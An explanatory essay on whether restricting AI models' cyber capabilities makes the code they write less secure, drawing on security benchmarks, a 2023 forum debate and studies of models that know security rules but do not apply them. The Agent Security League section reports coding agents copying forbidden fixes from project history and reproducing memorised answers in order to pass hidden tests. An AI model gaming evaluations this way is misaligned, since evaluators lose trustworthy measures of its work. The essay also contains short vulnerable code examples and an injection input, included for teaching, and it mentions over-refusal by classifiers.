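# Do capability restrictions on AI models make the code they write more or less secure?

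## What is restricted, and how the security of code is measured

Capability restrictions on AI models reduce what a model can do, or what it will do, in a chosen domain. AI developers apply them to cybersecurity so that attackers gain less from models that are good at finding holes in software. The same models also write ordinary code. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), a survey by a company that sells code scanners, reports that AI writes roughly half of all committed code in teams that have adopted AI coding tools. Critics of the restrictions argue that a model that reasons less well about security flaws will write code with more of them. Defenders answer that the restrictions target misuse and do not affect ordinary coding.

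A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that makes use of a vulnerability. Secure coding means writing code that does its job without introducing vulnerabilities. Take a website that looks up a user's record by name. In Python, a programmer could write the lookup in either of these ways:

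```python
# Joins strings: works, and is open to injection
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")

# Uses a placeholder: works, and is safe
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

If a visitor types `alice`, both versions return Alice's record. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the joined version sends the database a command whose condition is true for every row, and the visitor gets the whole table. This is SQL injection (SQL is the language of database queries). The joined line is the vulnerability, and the input is the exploit. The second version is secure because its placeholder makes the database treat the input as a name, not as part of the command.

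Both versions pass an ordinary test that looks up Alice. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) gives this as a reason why coding models have improved faster at writing working code than secure code. Broken code fails a test, and that failure can be used for training, but a working query made by joining strings produces no error.

### Five kinds of restriction

Developers can step in at five points, from before training begins to the moment a user's request arrives.

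1. Leaving data out of training. A language model starts by learning from an enormous body of text and code. The developer can take documents about attacks, such as exploit code and intrusion guides, out of that body beforehand.
2. Training-time reduction. Later in training, the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The developer can leave cyber tasks out of the practice, or train the model so that its cyber skill ends up lower than it would otherwise be.
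3. Unlearning. The developer changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest.
4. Refusal training. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests.
5. Classifiers. A separate AI system reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges risky. Without a fallback, the user gets a refusal. With one, the blocked request goes to a weaker model, which answers instead.

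Leaving out data, training-time reduction and unlearning are all meant to limit what the model knows or can do. Skipping practice on cyber tasks is probably the mildest of these, since the model keeps what it has read about injection attacks. Refusal training and classifiers are meant to limit only what the model will do, and they leave its knowledge in place.

This split matters a lot for the critics' argument. A loss of knowledge could plausibly affect every line a model writes, even when nobody mentions security. A classifier cannot have that effect because it doesn't change the model, so any answer it lets through is the one the model would have given without it. It can still do damage by withholding an answer or by passing the job to a weaker model that writes worse code. Refusal training targets behaviour but works by altering the model, so it could in principle have side effects on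 unrelated code.

Whether a classifier has a fallback can greatly change a measured score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI gave one restricted model 93% on graduate-level science questions when a weaker model retried the questions it had refused, and 56% when refusals counted as failures.

### Scanners and hidden tests

There are two main ways to score the security of code. The first is to use a static scanner, which analyses source code without running it. It can follow a piece of data from where a user enters it to where the program uses it, and it would flag the joined query above because `name` reaches the database as part of a command. Scanners need few resources and work on code that has no tests, but they flag some safe code and miss some real flaws.

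Veracode scores models this way, with its own scanner. Its test set has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw (SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection). Each task is a function with part of its body replaced by a comment describing what the missing code should do. The prompt contains nothing about security. Veracode picked these flaws partly because its scanner handles them accurately, which makes the scoring more trustworthy but the coverage narrower. Veracode also checks that the code compiles, but not that the function does its job.

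In a hidden security test, the evaluator runs the finished code and tries an action that should fail. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents the main benchmark of this type, SusVibes, which was developed at Carnegie Mellon University. "Vibe coding" means describing software in plain language to an AI agent and letting the agent write it. SusVibes has 200 tasks from 108 open-source Python projects (a later revision has 186 tasks), and each task comes from a vulnerability that the project's maintainers fixed.

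To make a task, the researchers take the version of the project just before the fix and delete the code of the affected feature. A language model then writes a request for that feature based on the deleted code. The existing tests serve as the functional tests, and the tests that the maintainers added with the fix serve as the security tests, which the agent never sees. A task is valid only if the version without the feature fails both sets of tests, the vulnerable version passes the functional tests but fails the security tests, and the fixed version passes both.

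One of the tasks is to write the password check in Django, a widely used web framework. The safe version takes about the same time whether or not the account has a usable password. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a version that passed the functional tests but returned immediately when there was no usable password. The difference in response time lets an attacker work out which usernames exist, which makes phishing and password guessing easier.

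SusVibes produces two scores, both measured as shares of all tasks. FuncPass is the share in which the model's code passes the functional tests. SecPass is the share in which the code also passes the hidden security tests. The agent gets one attempt at each task.

Neither number estimates how much AI-written code in general is vulnerable. SusVibes uses only tasks where human programmers wrote vulnerable code, so the original human code would score a SecPass of zero. Each security test also covers one known flaw, so a patch can pass it and still have a different one.

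### The Agent Security League

Most of the recent SusVibes scores come from the Agent Security League, a public leaderboard run by Endor Labs. The company sells code-security software and advertises it on the leaderboard page. Each entry pairs a model with a harness, the software that lets the model read files, run commands and edit code.

Compagna (2026), in *Agent Security League*, first repeated some of the Carnegie Mellon runs and got similar results, which differed by at most six points. With newer models, however, many agents copied the fix from the project's history, which was still in the project folders, even though the instructions forbade reading it. In the worst pairing of agent and model, Compagna confirmed such copying in 163 of 200 tasks. That pairing's SecPass fell from a raw 64% to 1.5% without the copied answers.

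Endor Labs now blocks access to the history, uses the prompt to forbid web lookups and searches the record of each run for signs of copying. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes a harder problem that remained, which is that a model may have memorised the fix during training. One model reproduced, word for word, a comment from the original fix about which file types a site may display "for security reasons", though the task did not contain that text. Other patches contained the official catalogue number of a vulnerability that nobody had mentioned to the agent. The audit confirmed 182 cases of cheating, of which 137 were memorised answers.

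The leaderboard counts a confirmed memorised answer as a failure. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that this lowered SecPass by 4 to 14 points for three Claude models under one harness. The rule makes sense for measuring reasoning about unfamiliar code, but it is somewhat harsh as a measure of what users receive, since a remembered fix protects them as well as a new one. A model restricted by training on less security material may also have memorised fewer fixes, so the size of any difference measured before and after the restriction could depend on whether the evaluator keeps or removes memorised fixes.

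Endor Labs also leaves 21 tasks out of the scoring because their security tests are unreasonably strict, which leaves 179 scored tasks. One of the excluded tasks, from the template library Jinja, requires an exact error message. An agent that rejected the malicious input with different wording failed the test, although its check was arguably broader than the official one. The excluded tasks still help detect copying, because an agent that produces the exact wording has probably copied it.

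Scores vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. Compagna puts the uncertainty at 2–3 percentage points, or about four or five of the 179 tasks. So a small drop after a developer introduces a restriction is, by itself, weak evidence that the restriction caused it.

The harness can make a bigger difference than that. In June 2026, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 84.9% FuncPass and 24.0% SecPass in the Cursor harness, and at 62.6% and 22.4% in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. A comparison between a restricted and an unrestricted model needs the same harness for both.

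### The secure share of working code

SecPass mixes two things, how often the code works and how often working code is secure. Dividing removes the first:

$$\text{secure share of working code} = \frac{\text{SecPass}}{\text{FuncPass}}$$

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a model attempts 200 tasks and writes working code for 160 of them, and that 48 of those solutions are also secure. FuncPass is 80%, SecPass is 24%, and the secure share is 24/80, or 30%. The developer then adds a restriction, and the model starts refusing some of the tasks. Now 100 solutions work, and 35 of those are also secure. FuncPass falls to 50% and SecPass to 17.5%, but the secure share rises to 35%. Users get less working code, but it is slightly more secure on average, even though the lower SecPass suggests the opposite.

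Compagna wrote at the leaderboard's launch that about 83% of the code the best agents generate in realistic tasks contains vulnerabilities. That figure appears to be 100% minus the best SecPass at the time, 17.3%, and if so, it counts non-working code as vulnerable. The pairing that scored 17.3% had a FuncPass of 62.6%, so about 72% of its working solutions failed the security tests, which is still a bad result.

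The ratio can mislead because a model that solves only half the tasks may have solved the easy half, where secure code is also easy to write. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared models only on tasks that all of them had solved. On that common set, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, against 18.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet, even though Claude solved two to three times as many tasks overall. So one model can be better than another at writing code that works but worse at writing code that is secure, even when no restriction is involved.

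### The baseline in 2026

Any effect of restrictions would change a flaw rate that is already high. In its July 2026 report, Veracode found a known flaw in about 44% of tasks, averaged over 11 recent models, compared with 45% in its first report a year earlier. Veracode pays for this work itself, and a high flaw rate is good for its sales.

Pass rates varied widely around the average, depending on the type of flaw. Models passed 87% of the cryptography tasks and 83% of the SQL injection tasks, but only 15% of the tasks on cross-site scripting (untrusted text that runs as code in a visitor's browser) and 12% of those on log injection (untrusted text that forges entries in a program's records). According to Veracode, using a placeholder in a database query is always the safer choice, so a model can learn to do it routinely, but to avoid cross-site scripting or log injection, it has to work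 out which data came from a user and where that data will end up.

This seems like the survey's most useful finding for the dispute over restrictions. A model can use placeholders without knowing any attacks, but tracing hostile input through a program is much closer to what an attacker does when looking for a way in. If a restriction harms secure coding, flaws like log injection are therefore a natural place to look for the harm. But models already fail on these flaws nearly every time, so a further drop would be hard to detect.

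On October 29 Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began. Models completed an average of 62% of tasks without a flaw, and the two best models reached a record 73%. The release gives the previous high as 68%, although Veracode's July report mentions a 72% from the year before. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, Vonk (2026) found that among the four kinds of flaw, only the pass rate for cross-site scripting had changed noticeably, from 15% to 18%, which is too little to raise the average by six points. The October round also covered 18 models, up from 11 in July, so newer and stronger entrants may account for much of the gain. The pass rates for the four kinds of flaw average only 50.4%, and Vonk could not reconcile this with the reported 62%. July's figures have a similar gap, and one possible explanation is that the breakdowns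 pool older models with the new ones.

Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report, a research organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests used SusVibes and CyberSecEval, an older benchmark of short code snippets. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that the models produced working code 83–95% of the time, and code that was both working and secure 24–36% of the time. The application-security company Checkmarx paid for the study but, according to its page *The Weather Report*, Kabanov's organisation kept full control over the design and conclusions. The Checkmarx page gives the 24–36% as a share of the working code, while Lagonsin gives it as a share of all answers. Because nearly all the code worked, this difference changes the secure share by at most about seven points.

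Kabanov also changed the instructions. A plain request to follow security best practice added 1 to 8 points on the SusVibes tasks. Requiring the model to list likely threats before coding and review its code for security afterwards brought the share of solutions that were both secure and working to 47–56%, but took four to five times as much computation. These gains are large relative to the noise in the benchmark, and the models were unchanged.

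The leaderboard figures from September 2026 are similar. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, calculated secure shares of 30% to 44% for five pairings of model and harness. Haynes works for Endor Labs, so every one of these surveys has funding from a company that sells tools for finding flaws. The Carnegie Mellon study, which had some support from HydroX AI and free model access from Google, is a partial check on them. It found an even lower secure share in 2025's models, about a fifth for its best-performing pairing.

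### Three outcomes that the debate merges

Critics who say that restrictions make software less secure may mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not support the others.

A restricted model may write less secure code. For example, it might write a login page with a vulnerability that the unrestricted model would have avoided. If restrictions have this effect, a smaller share of the model's working code will be secure, and this should be true even on tasks that both versions of the model can solve.

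A restricted model may repair fewer of the vulnerabilities already in a piece of software. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular web framework, saw this when comparing models. Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts at a repair task worded like the report of a penetration test, which is a simulated attack that an owner commissions on its own system. Its successor fixed every problem in the same report. The test was small, but this kind of failure harms a defender even though the model adds no insecure code. SusVibes would not measure it directly, because its tasks are requests for features, with no indication that a vulnerability exists.

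The user may also get no code at all, because the model refuses or a classifier blocks the request. In SusVibes this lowers both FuncPass and SecPass. Crashes and timeouts do the same, and in Haynes's figures GPT-6 Astra ran out of time on 29 tasks. Someone therefore has to read the transcripts to tell whether a fall in FuncPass comes from over-refusal. The effect of a refusal on security depends on what the user does next. A developer may turn to another model and lose only a few minutes, or may give up on a security check and ship the flaw it would have found.

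## The 2023 proposal to keep attack knowledge out of training data

On 17 November 2023, ShayBenMoshe, who has a doctorate in mathematics and a background in cybersecurity research, posted *On excluding dangerous information from training* on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI risk. The post proposed that AI developers keep certain dangerous information, including offensive cybersecurity, out of the training data of their most capable models. The thread has only five comments, three of them by ShayBenMoshe, but it contains an early version of the critics' argument that restrictions make code less secure, and a serious reply to it.

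The list of cybersecurity material to remove included exploit techniques, hacking tools such as Metasploit, every entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and the protections that compilers and operating systems use against attacks. It also included whole classes of vulnerability, such as the heap overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. ShayBenMoshe was less sure about removing the source code of common targets, such as Linux's networking code.

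ShayBenMoshe expected the filter to be easy to build by training a small language model to recognise text containing attack knowledge. The filter would still work if it missed some documents, because language models need many examples to learn anything well. ShayBenMoshe also expected it to do little harm to legitimate users, since most never need this material and those who do, such as penetration testers and militaries, could train narrow models of their own. A criminal would have to train an advanced model from scratch, or obtain an existing model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and train it further.

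Six months earlier, a blog post called *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) had also proposed removing training documents, in this case those about how AI models work and how people detect misaligned ones. It was similarly optimistic, guessing that developers could get large safety gains "at almost no general capability cost".

### The objection and its premises

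One commenter replied that a model trained without cybersecurity information "will write insecure code". If the model writes a lot of code for the internet, and nobody with security knowledge reviews it, the flaws will end up in running software. Some of them would let outsiders run commands on the machine, which in practice gives computing power to botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals use to attack third parties. Some of the harm would therefore fall on people who had never used the model.

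The commenter also considered a best case, in which the model warns users that it can't write secure code and tells them to get it elsewhere. The commenter expected many users to decide that the warning didn't apply to them because they were in a hurry. Leaving all code out of training would at least avoid this problem, because users would see that the model couldn't program. If a model can program but lacks security knowledge, its code appears to solve the user's problem even when it is insecure.

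Spelled out, the objection has three premises:

1. Writing secure code requires knowledge of how attackers break code.
2. The restriction removes that knowledge from the model.
3. Nothing downstream, such as a review, a scanner or a warning, makes up for the loss.

If all three are true, the restriction puts more vulnerabilities into running software. Refuting any one of them would break the argument.

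Refuting the claim that secure coding requires attack knowledge would take a model that has little such knowledge but writes code as secure as that of an equally skilled, better-informed model. Such a model seems likely to match the better-informed one on some flaws, since models already avoid most SQL injection, apparently by habit. Current models' poor results on log injection suggest that their attack knowledge isn't enough to prevent that flaw, but don't show whether they need that knowledge to do better.

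Attack knowledge may also be only part of what a secure programmer needs. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue about computer security, describes half the skill as "defending against mistakes in your own assumptions". In its example, an ordinarily cautious programmer stores a file of passwords somewhere hard to access, while a better one is bothered by having to assume that nobody will ever read it. The standard way to avoid that assumption is to store only hashes, scrambled versions from which the passwords are hard to recover. A model could learn this way of thinking without studying exploits. But a programmer can't question every assumption, and knowing which ones attackers have broken before helps a lot in choosing which to question, so the dialogue weakens the premise without refuting it.

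The second premise, that the restriction removes the knowledge, is false if the model can still reason about attacks afterwards. It is false for classifiers, which do not change the model. A data filter might also remove less knowledge than its designers hope. *Data filtration*, an explainer from BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety, warns that a model trained without weapons instructions might still work them out from harmless-looking scientific papers.

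A coding agent could also look up attack knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. ShayBenMoshe thought in 2023 that models able to do this well were still some way off, but by 2026 Endor Labs had to forbid web lookups in its tests. Such lookups make a filter less harmful to the model's code and less useful against attackers, though perhaps not equally. An attacker will tell the agent exactly what to search for, whereas an agent writing a login page will search for timing attacks only if it already suspects they exist.

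The premise that no later step makes up for the loss can be tested by seeing whether ordinary checks catch the extra flaws before release. Scanners could catch some, such as log injection, which Veracode's scanner detects accurately.

Written instructions could help too. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) publishes rules that developers can give to a coding assistant. One rule is to use constant-time comparison (a check that takes equally long whether or not the values match) where timing could leak secrets such as password hashes. But a model could follow this rule and still skip the comparison for some accounts, the mistake Claude 4 Sonnet made in the Django password check.

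The evidence about users supports the commenter's view. Aalto University's course page *Software Security and Large Language Models* cites research suggesting that people who work with an AI assistant may write more vulnerable code and still tend to believe it is secure. People who are confident in their code have little reason to heed a warning. Insecure code from today's models could also end up in the training data of later ones, a feedback loop that *Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, lists among the risks.

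### Knowledge for defence and knowledge for attack

ShayBenMoshe disagreed with the comment but conceded that a model that knew nothing about cybersecurity might write less secure code. ShayBenMoshe argued that writing safe code "requires quite different knowledge from offensive cybersecurity". A developer has to know the common vulnerabilities, many of which are ordinary bugs, and how to avoid them. ShayBenMoshe agreed that this information should probably stay in the training data, at least for models that complete code.

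The rest could still be left out of the training data. Exploit techniques are of no use to someone building a website. Exploit mitigations, the protections built into compilers and operating systems, work without the developer doing anything. Lists of vulnerabilities from the past few years don't help anyone write new code, but they help attackers break into unpatched systems.

This reply is good, but it drops part of the original proposal, which listed classes of vulnerability for removal. The exemption for models that complete code would also cover more models now than in 2023. The leading coding models of 2026 are general-purpose, so it would apply to nearly all of them.

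The narrower proposal also needs a more precise filter. Recognising text about hacking is fairly easy, but this filter has to separate text that explains how to avoid a flaw from text that explains how to exploit it. Often the same text does both. A typical tutorial on SQL injection shows the unsafe query, then the input that breaks it, then the fix, so deleting the tutorial to remove the attack also removes the defensive lesson.

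ShayBenMoshe argued that a filter that missed some material would be good enough because models need many examples to learn something. By the same reasoning, a model needs many examples of a flaw before it reliably avoids it, and the catalogue of specific vulnerabilities contains many. ShayBenMoshe raised this possibility in the reply and expected the effect to be insignificant, but gave no evidence.

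Neither side ran a test. ShayBenMoshe later suggested CyberSecEval, the benchmark Kabanov used in 2026, as a way to test this, but had not checked it and would not vouch for it.

### Three items to test the split

SQL injection mostly supports ShayBenMoshe, because a developer can follow the rule to use placeholders without studying any attacks. The rule has a gap, though. A placeholder can stand for a value, such as a name, but not for the name of a column. If a page lets visitors choose which column to sort by, the programmer has to do something else:

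```python
# Joins strings, but only after checking against a fixed list
if column not in ("name", "joined"):
    raise ValueError("unknown column")
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users ORDER BY " + column)
```

This code is safe even though it joins strings. A model that had learned only "use placeholders" would find that the placeholder doesn't sort anything, and might then join the strings without the check. To write this code safely, the model needs to understand why joining strings is dangerous. The revised proposal would keep that explanation because it concerns the general class of flaw, provided the filter doesn't delete the tutorials that contain it.

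In return-oriented programming, an attacker who can already corrupt a program's memory chains together fragments of the program's own code to make it do something new. The split between attack knowledge and defensive knowledge works very well here, because developers need to prevent the memory corruption, and they do that the same way whatever the attacker would have done next.

The related claim that developers need not pay attention to mitigations is a little too strong, because many compilers offer them as settings. One setting adds a "stack cookie", a marker value used to detect when something has overwritten the memory around it. A model that writes build scripts can turn this protection off, and a model that had never read about it might do so to get rid of an error message. This hardly matters for most programmers, but it does for people who work on operating systems, browsers or embedded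 devices.

A memory-size overflow is the hardest case for the split. Suppose a program written in C reads a file that begins with the number of records it contains, and each record takes 16 bytes:

```c
uint32_t size = count * 16;       /* count comes from the file */
char *records = malloc(size);     /* reserves that many bytes */
fread(records, 16, count, file);  /* reads count records into them */
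```

The variable `size` has 32 bits, so it can only hold numbers below $2^{32}$, and anything larger wraps around to start again from zero. An attacker can put $2^{28}+1$ in the file as the number of records:

$$(2^{28}+1)\times 16 = 2^{32}+16 \;\longrightarrow\; 16$$

The program then reserves 16 bytes, enough for one record, but reads every record in the file. Each record after the first overwrites other memory, and many exploits begin this way. A single line fixes this by rejecting any `count` above `UINT32_MAX / 16`.

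No ordinary file would trigger this bug. To see that the line is necessary, a programmer has to ask what number a hostile sender could choose to make the multiplication wrap, which is the same question an attacker would ask. ShayBenMoshe's original list would have removed discussions of such overflows as vulnerabilities. The revised list would keep the general explanation but still remove the catalogue entries and write-ups of particular cases, which probably contain much of the detailed writing about this bug.

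Keeping attack knowledge out of training data therefore works best for knowledge of what attackers do after they get into a system, and worst for knowledge of how to find vulnerabilities, because developers need that too.

### Could removing unsafe examples help?

ShayBenMoshe also mentioned in a parenthesis, but set aside, the possibility that unsafe code in the training data might cause a model to write more unsafe code. This is plausible because a language model learns to imitate its training data. If the data contains thousands of database queries made by joining strings, the model will sometimes write one, and it should do so less often if the data contains fewer of them.

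However, a filter for attack knowledge would remove the wrong examples. A joined query in an abandoned hobby project doesn't mention hacking, so the filter would leave it in. The same query in a security tutorial comes with an explanation of the flaw, and the filter might well remove it. Most of the unsafe code the model then saw would not be labelled as unsafe. A filter that removed flawed code from ordinary projects could have the effect ShayBenMoshe had in mind, but that would be a code-quality measure and would do little to keep attack knowledge from criminals.

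BlueDot Impact makes the related point that examples of misinformation may help a model recognise it. It suggests training several versions of a model on different amounts of the harmful material to see which gives the safest output. For code, this experiment would need at least three versions: one trained on everything, one without the writing about attacks, and one without the unsafe code from ordinary projects.

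### Do restrictions stay within their target?

Defenders of more recent restrictions usually argue instead that the restrictions target misuse rather than code quality, so ordinary coding should be unaffected. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) is a clear example. OpenAI's models had improved from 27% to 76% on a set of hacking challenges between August and November of that year. In response, the company said it was training its models to refuse requests that would enable "clear cyber abuse" while staying as helpful as possible for defence and education. It also said it would monitor use and might block an answer or send a request to a less capable model. Anthropic has taken a similar approach by publishing a list of permitted uses.

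OpenAI says that attackers and defenders often use the same underlying knowledge and techniques, and that restricting knowledge cannot be enough on its own. It does not rely on ShayBenMoshe's split, but the two positions are compatible because OpenAI is talking about security work such as auditing and patching, while ShayBenMoshe was talking about writing new code. A model could write new code without adding flaws even if it had lost the knowledge it needs to repair existing ones.

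In premise form, the defenders' argument is short:

1. The restriction targets misuse.
2. A restriction has no effect outside its target.

Together, the premises imply that the security of ordinary code stays the same. Defenders often state only the first premise, which describes what the developer intends. Good intentions are not evidence for the second premise, which is about what the restriction does.

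How a restriction could fail depends on its type. A data filter can remove useful documents along with harmful ones. Unlearning can damage knowledge related to what it erases, an effect researchers have since measured for cybersecurity. Refusal training can make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a classifier can block them too.

The most encouraging evidence comes from filtering out information about weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic tested a filter that removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. On questions about harmful capabilities, where random guessing would score 25%, the model's accuracy fell from about 33.7% to 30.8%. That removed a third of its lead over guessing, and the model kept its other abilities. Another team filtered out material related to biological risks. The University of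 Oxford reports that this team's filter removed 8–9% of the data and preserved the model's general knowledge. The filtered model also resisted more than 300 million tokens (word fragments) of further training meant to teach it the missing material. Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers, calls the method effective in a summary, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, but says that open questions remain.

These results show that a filter can remove a narrow area of knowledge without making a model worse in general. They are weaker evidence about code, because few users of a general-purpose model need knowledge close to weapons design, while programmers constantly use models for work close to hacking. Developers typically check for side effects by confirming that a restricted model still does well on general knowledge and coding tests, but a model could become much worse at writing secure code without scoring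 lower on them.

A proper test would compare the same model with and without the restriction, in the same harness. The premise would gain support if, on the tasks that both versions solved, the same share of each version's working code was secure, including on tasks where the model has to trace hostile input through a program. The two versions would also have to repair existing flaws equally well, and the restricted version would have to refuse almost no ordinary requests. A lower share of secure code from the restricted version on the shared tasks would refute the premise. If the drop came mostly from flaws like log injection and memory-size overflows, and grew as the developer tightened the restriction, that would be good evidence that lost attack knowledge caused it. For a classifier, the test should examine the record of blocked requests and the security of the code that the fallback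 model wrote in response to them.

A single run of such a test could easily miss real harm. An unrestricted model with a SecPass of 25% on the Agent Security League's 179 tasks would produce about 45 secure solutions. If the restriction eliminated one in ten of these, the model would produce four or five fewer, about as many as Compagna expects to change between runs of the same model. Evaluators would have to run both versions many times, or use many more tasks, before concluding that a restriction had no effect on code security.

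## Models that write flaws they can recognise

Models can often spot a security flaw they have just written. This suggests that they don't write insecure code only because they lack security knowledge, the cause that the 2023 objection assumes. *The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) describes models that write code with an SQL injection flaw and, if asked a minute later, name the bug, explain the danger and supply the fix. One model in *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) put the comment "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!" next to its own code.

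This matters for the dispute because removing knowledge from a model can only make its code worse if the model was using that knowledge.

### Scoring knowledge and code separately

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review paper), Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured what models know about secure coding and, separately, how secure their code is. They call the difference the knowledge–actuation gap.

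The knowledge score comes from a quiz of 6,382 questions based on 456 published rules. About half the questions are based on rules from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on web security, and the rest on the CERT rules for C and C++. The questions cover what a rule says, why breaking it creates a vulnerability, how to apply it and when it applies. One describes a page that returns another user's profile without a permission check, and asks whether the cause is unsanitised input or a missing authorisation check. Language models wrote and checked the questions. A person who reviewed 100 of them found the answer key correct for 93, so the quiz probably can't distinguish well between models that score above 90%.

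The code score comes from two benchmarks that have both functional tests and attack tests, so the results are SecPass scores. CWEval has 119 short functions in five languages. BaxBench has 392 tasks, and in each one the model builds the server side of a small web application. The gap is the quiz score minus SecPass, in percentage points.

| Model | Quiz (%) | CWEval SecPass (%) | Gap | BaxBench SecPass (%) | Gap |
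|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 92.3 | 60.5 | 31.8 | 34.2 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91.7 | 40.3 | 51.4 | 11.5 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 91.3 | 47.1 | 44.2 | 18.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.6 | 41.2 | 49.4 | 3.8 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 90.5 | 58.8 | 31.7 | 34.9 | 55.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.1 | 55.5 | 34.6 | 28.1 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.2 | 29.4 | 58.8 | 0.5 | 87.7 |
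| CodeLlama-13B | 74.4 | 21.8 | 52.6 | 0.5 | 73.9 |

Patir and colleagues report an average gap of 47.9 points on CWEval and 72.9 on BaxBench. Their published CWEval scores give about 47 points for the four main models without any help, but about 39 once the runs with security prompts or a harness are included. In the best of those runs, a harness raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's SecPass from 60.5% to 91.6%, which nearly closed the gap. The model itself hadn't changed, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of its failures without the harness.

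The gap is a rough measure because the quiz and the programming test use different scales. Code that doesn't work also widens it. Only 12.8% of Qwen2.5-14B's BaxBench applications worked at all, so most of its gap on that benchmark has little to do with security. A model can also have a smaller gap because it knows less. CodeLlama-13B has a smaller BaxBench gap than Llama-3.1-8B only because its quiz score is lower, as both have a SecPass of 0.5%. A restriction that erased security knowledge could therefore shrink the gap without making any code safer, so SecPass is the better number to compare before and after a restriction.

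Knowledge predicts secure code to some extent. Across ten models (the eight above and two security-trained versions of Qwen2.5-14B), the rank correlation between quiz score and CWEval SecPass is 0.71, where 1 would mean that both scores rank the models in the same order. But most of this correlation comes from the three models with the lowest quiz scores. Among the seven that scored above 90%, it is only about 0.14. Extra knowledge may stop helping once a model has enough of it, or the quiz may be too easy to separate the better models, but seven models are too few to tell.

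### Security training moves the failures

The two security-trained models show what happens when developers try to train secure coding into a model directly. SafeCoder learned from examples of secure and insecure code, and PurpCodeRL from rewards. Neither scored higher on the quiz than the original Qwen2.5-14B. Per 100 CWEval tasks, their results were roughly:

| Model | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Not working |
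|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41 | 28 | 31 |
| SafeCoder | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| PurpCodeRL | 30 | 21 | 49 |

Both wrote less insecure working code, but they lost at least as much to code that didn't work. Patir and colleagues conclude that security tuning "shifts where failures land". This fits CWEval well, though SafeCoder's differences there amount to only a few tasks. It fits BaxBench less well, because SafeCoder's SecPass on that benchmark was 8.4%, against 3.8% for the original model. (An appendix gives SafeCoder 4.8%, which would make the gain much smaller.)

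One of SafeCoder's failures involved a web header. A web server's response begins with headers, one per line, such as `Content-Language: en`. Suppose the server copies a visitor's input into a header, and the input contains a line break:

```text
en\r\nSet-Cookie: session=abc123
```

The characters `\r\n` end the line, so the browser treats the rest as a second header and stores a cookie that the attacker chose. This is called response splitting. SafeCoder did check the input, and a simplified version of its code would look like this:

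```python
if name not in ALLOWED_HEADERS:
    raise ValueError("unknown header")
value.encode("utf-8")                   # fails only on invalid text
response += name + ": " + value + "\r\n"
```

UTF-8, a standard way of storing text, allows line breaks, so the attack passes the check. Rejecting any value that contains `\r` or `\n` would fix this. The AI judges credited the code with following the rules on validating input and encoding output, which it did in a sense, but it validated the wrong property.

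This case is weaker evidence against the critics than it seems. The model applied a defensive rule, "validate input". But as with the memory-size overflow, choosing the right check requires knowing what an attacker would send. The code alone doesn't show whether SafeCoder lacked that knowledge or failed to use it.

A larger study suggests that models often fail to apply their security knowledge. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) ran 32 models on CWEval and found that nearly all of them kept failing on response splitting and log injection. Removing line breaks from the input is a simple fix for both. More than half of GPT-5's working solutions for response splitting were secure, an improvement that its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly lost. Missing knowledge about line breaks seems unlikely to explain the decline.

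### Proving that code is flawed

Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, tested seven models on 500 programming requests where security matters, such as a C function that reads `n` integers from a file into newly reserved memory. Their detector first looks for suspicious lines, such as this one:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

This is the memory-size overflow again, with 4 bytes per item. The detector turns the line into a formula and passes it to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Here the formula asks whether any 32-bit number $n$ satisfies

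$$(4n \bmod 2^{32}) < n$$

Z3 can return $n = 2^{30}+1$, for which the product wraps around to 4 bytes, enough space for only one integer. In this study, a proof is a specific input of this kind.

The detector found flaws in 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. It had proofs for 1,055 findings, and the rest matched known unsafe patterns. Rates ranged from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The rate was highest for requests involving integer arithmetic, at 87%, and lowest for those involving cryptography, at 25%.

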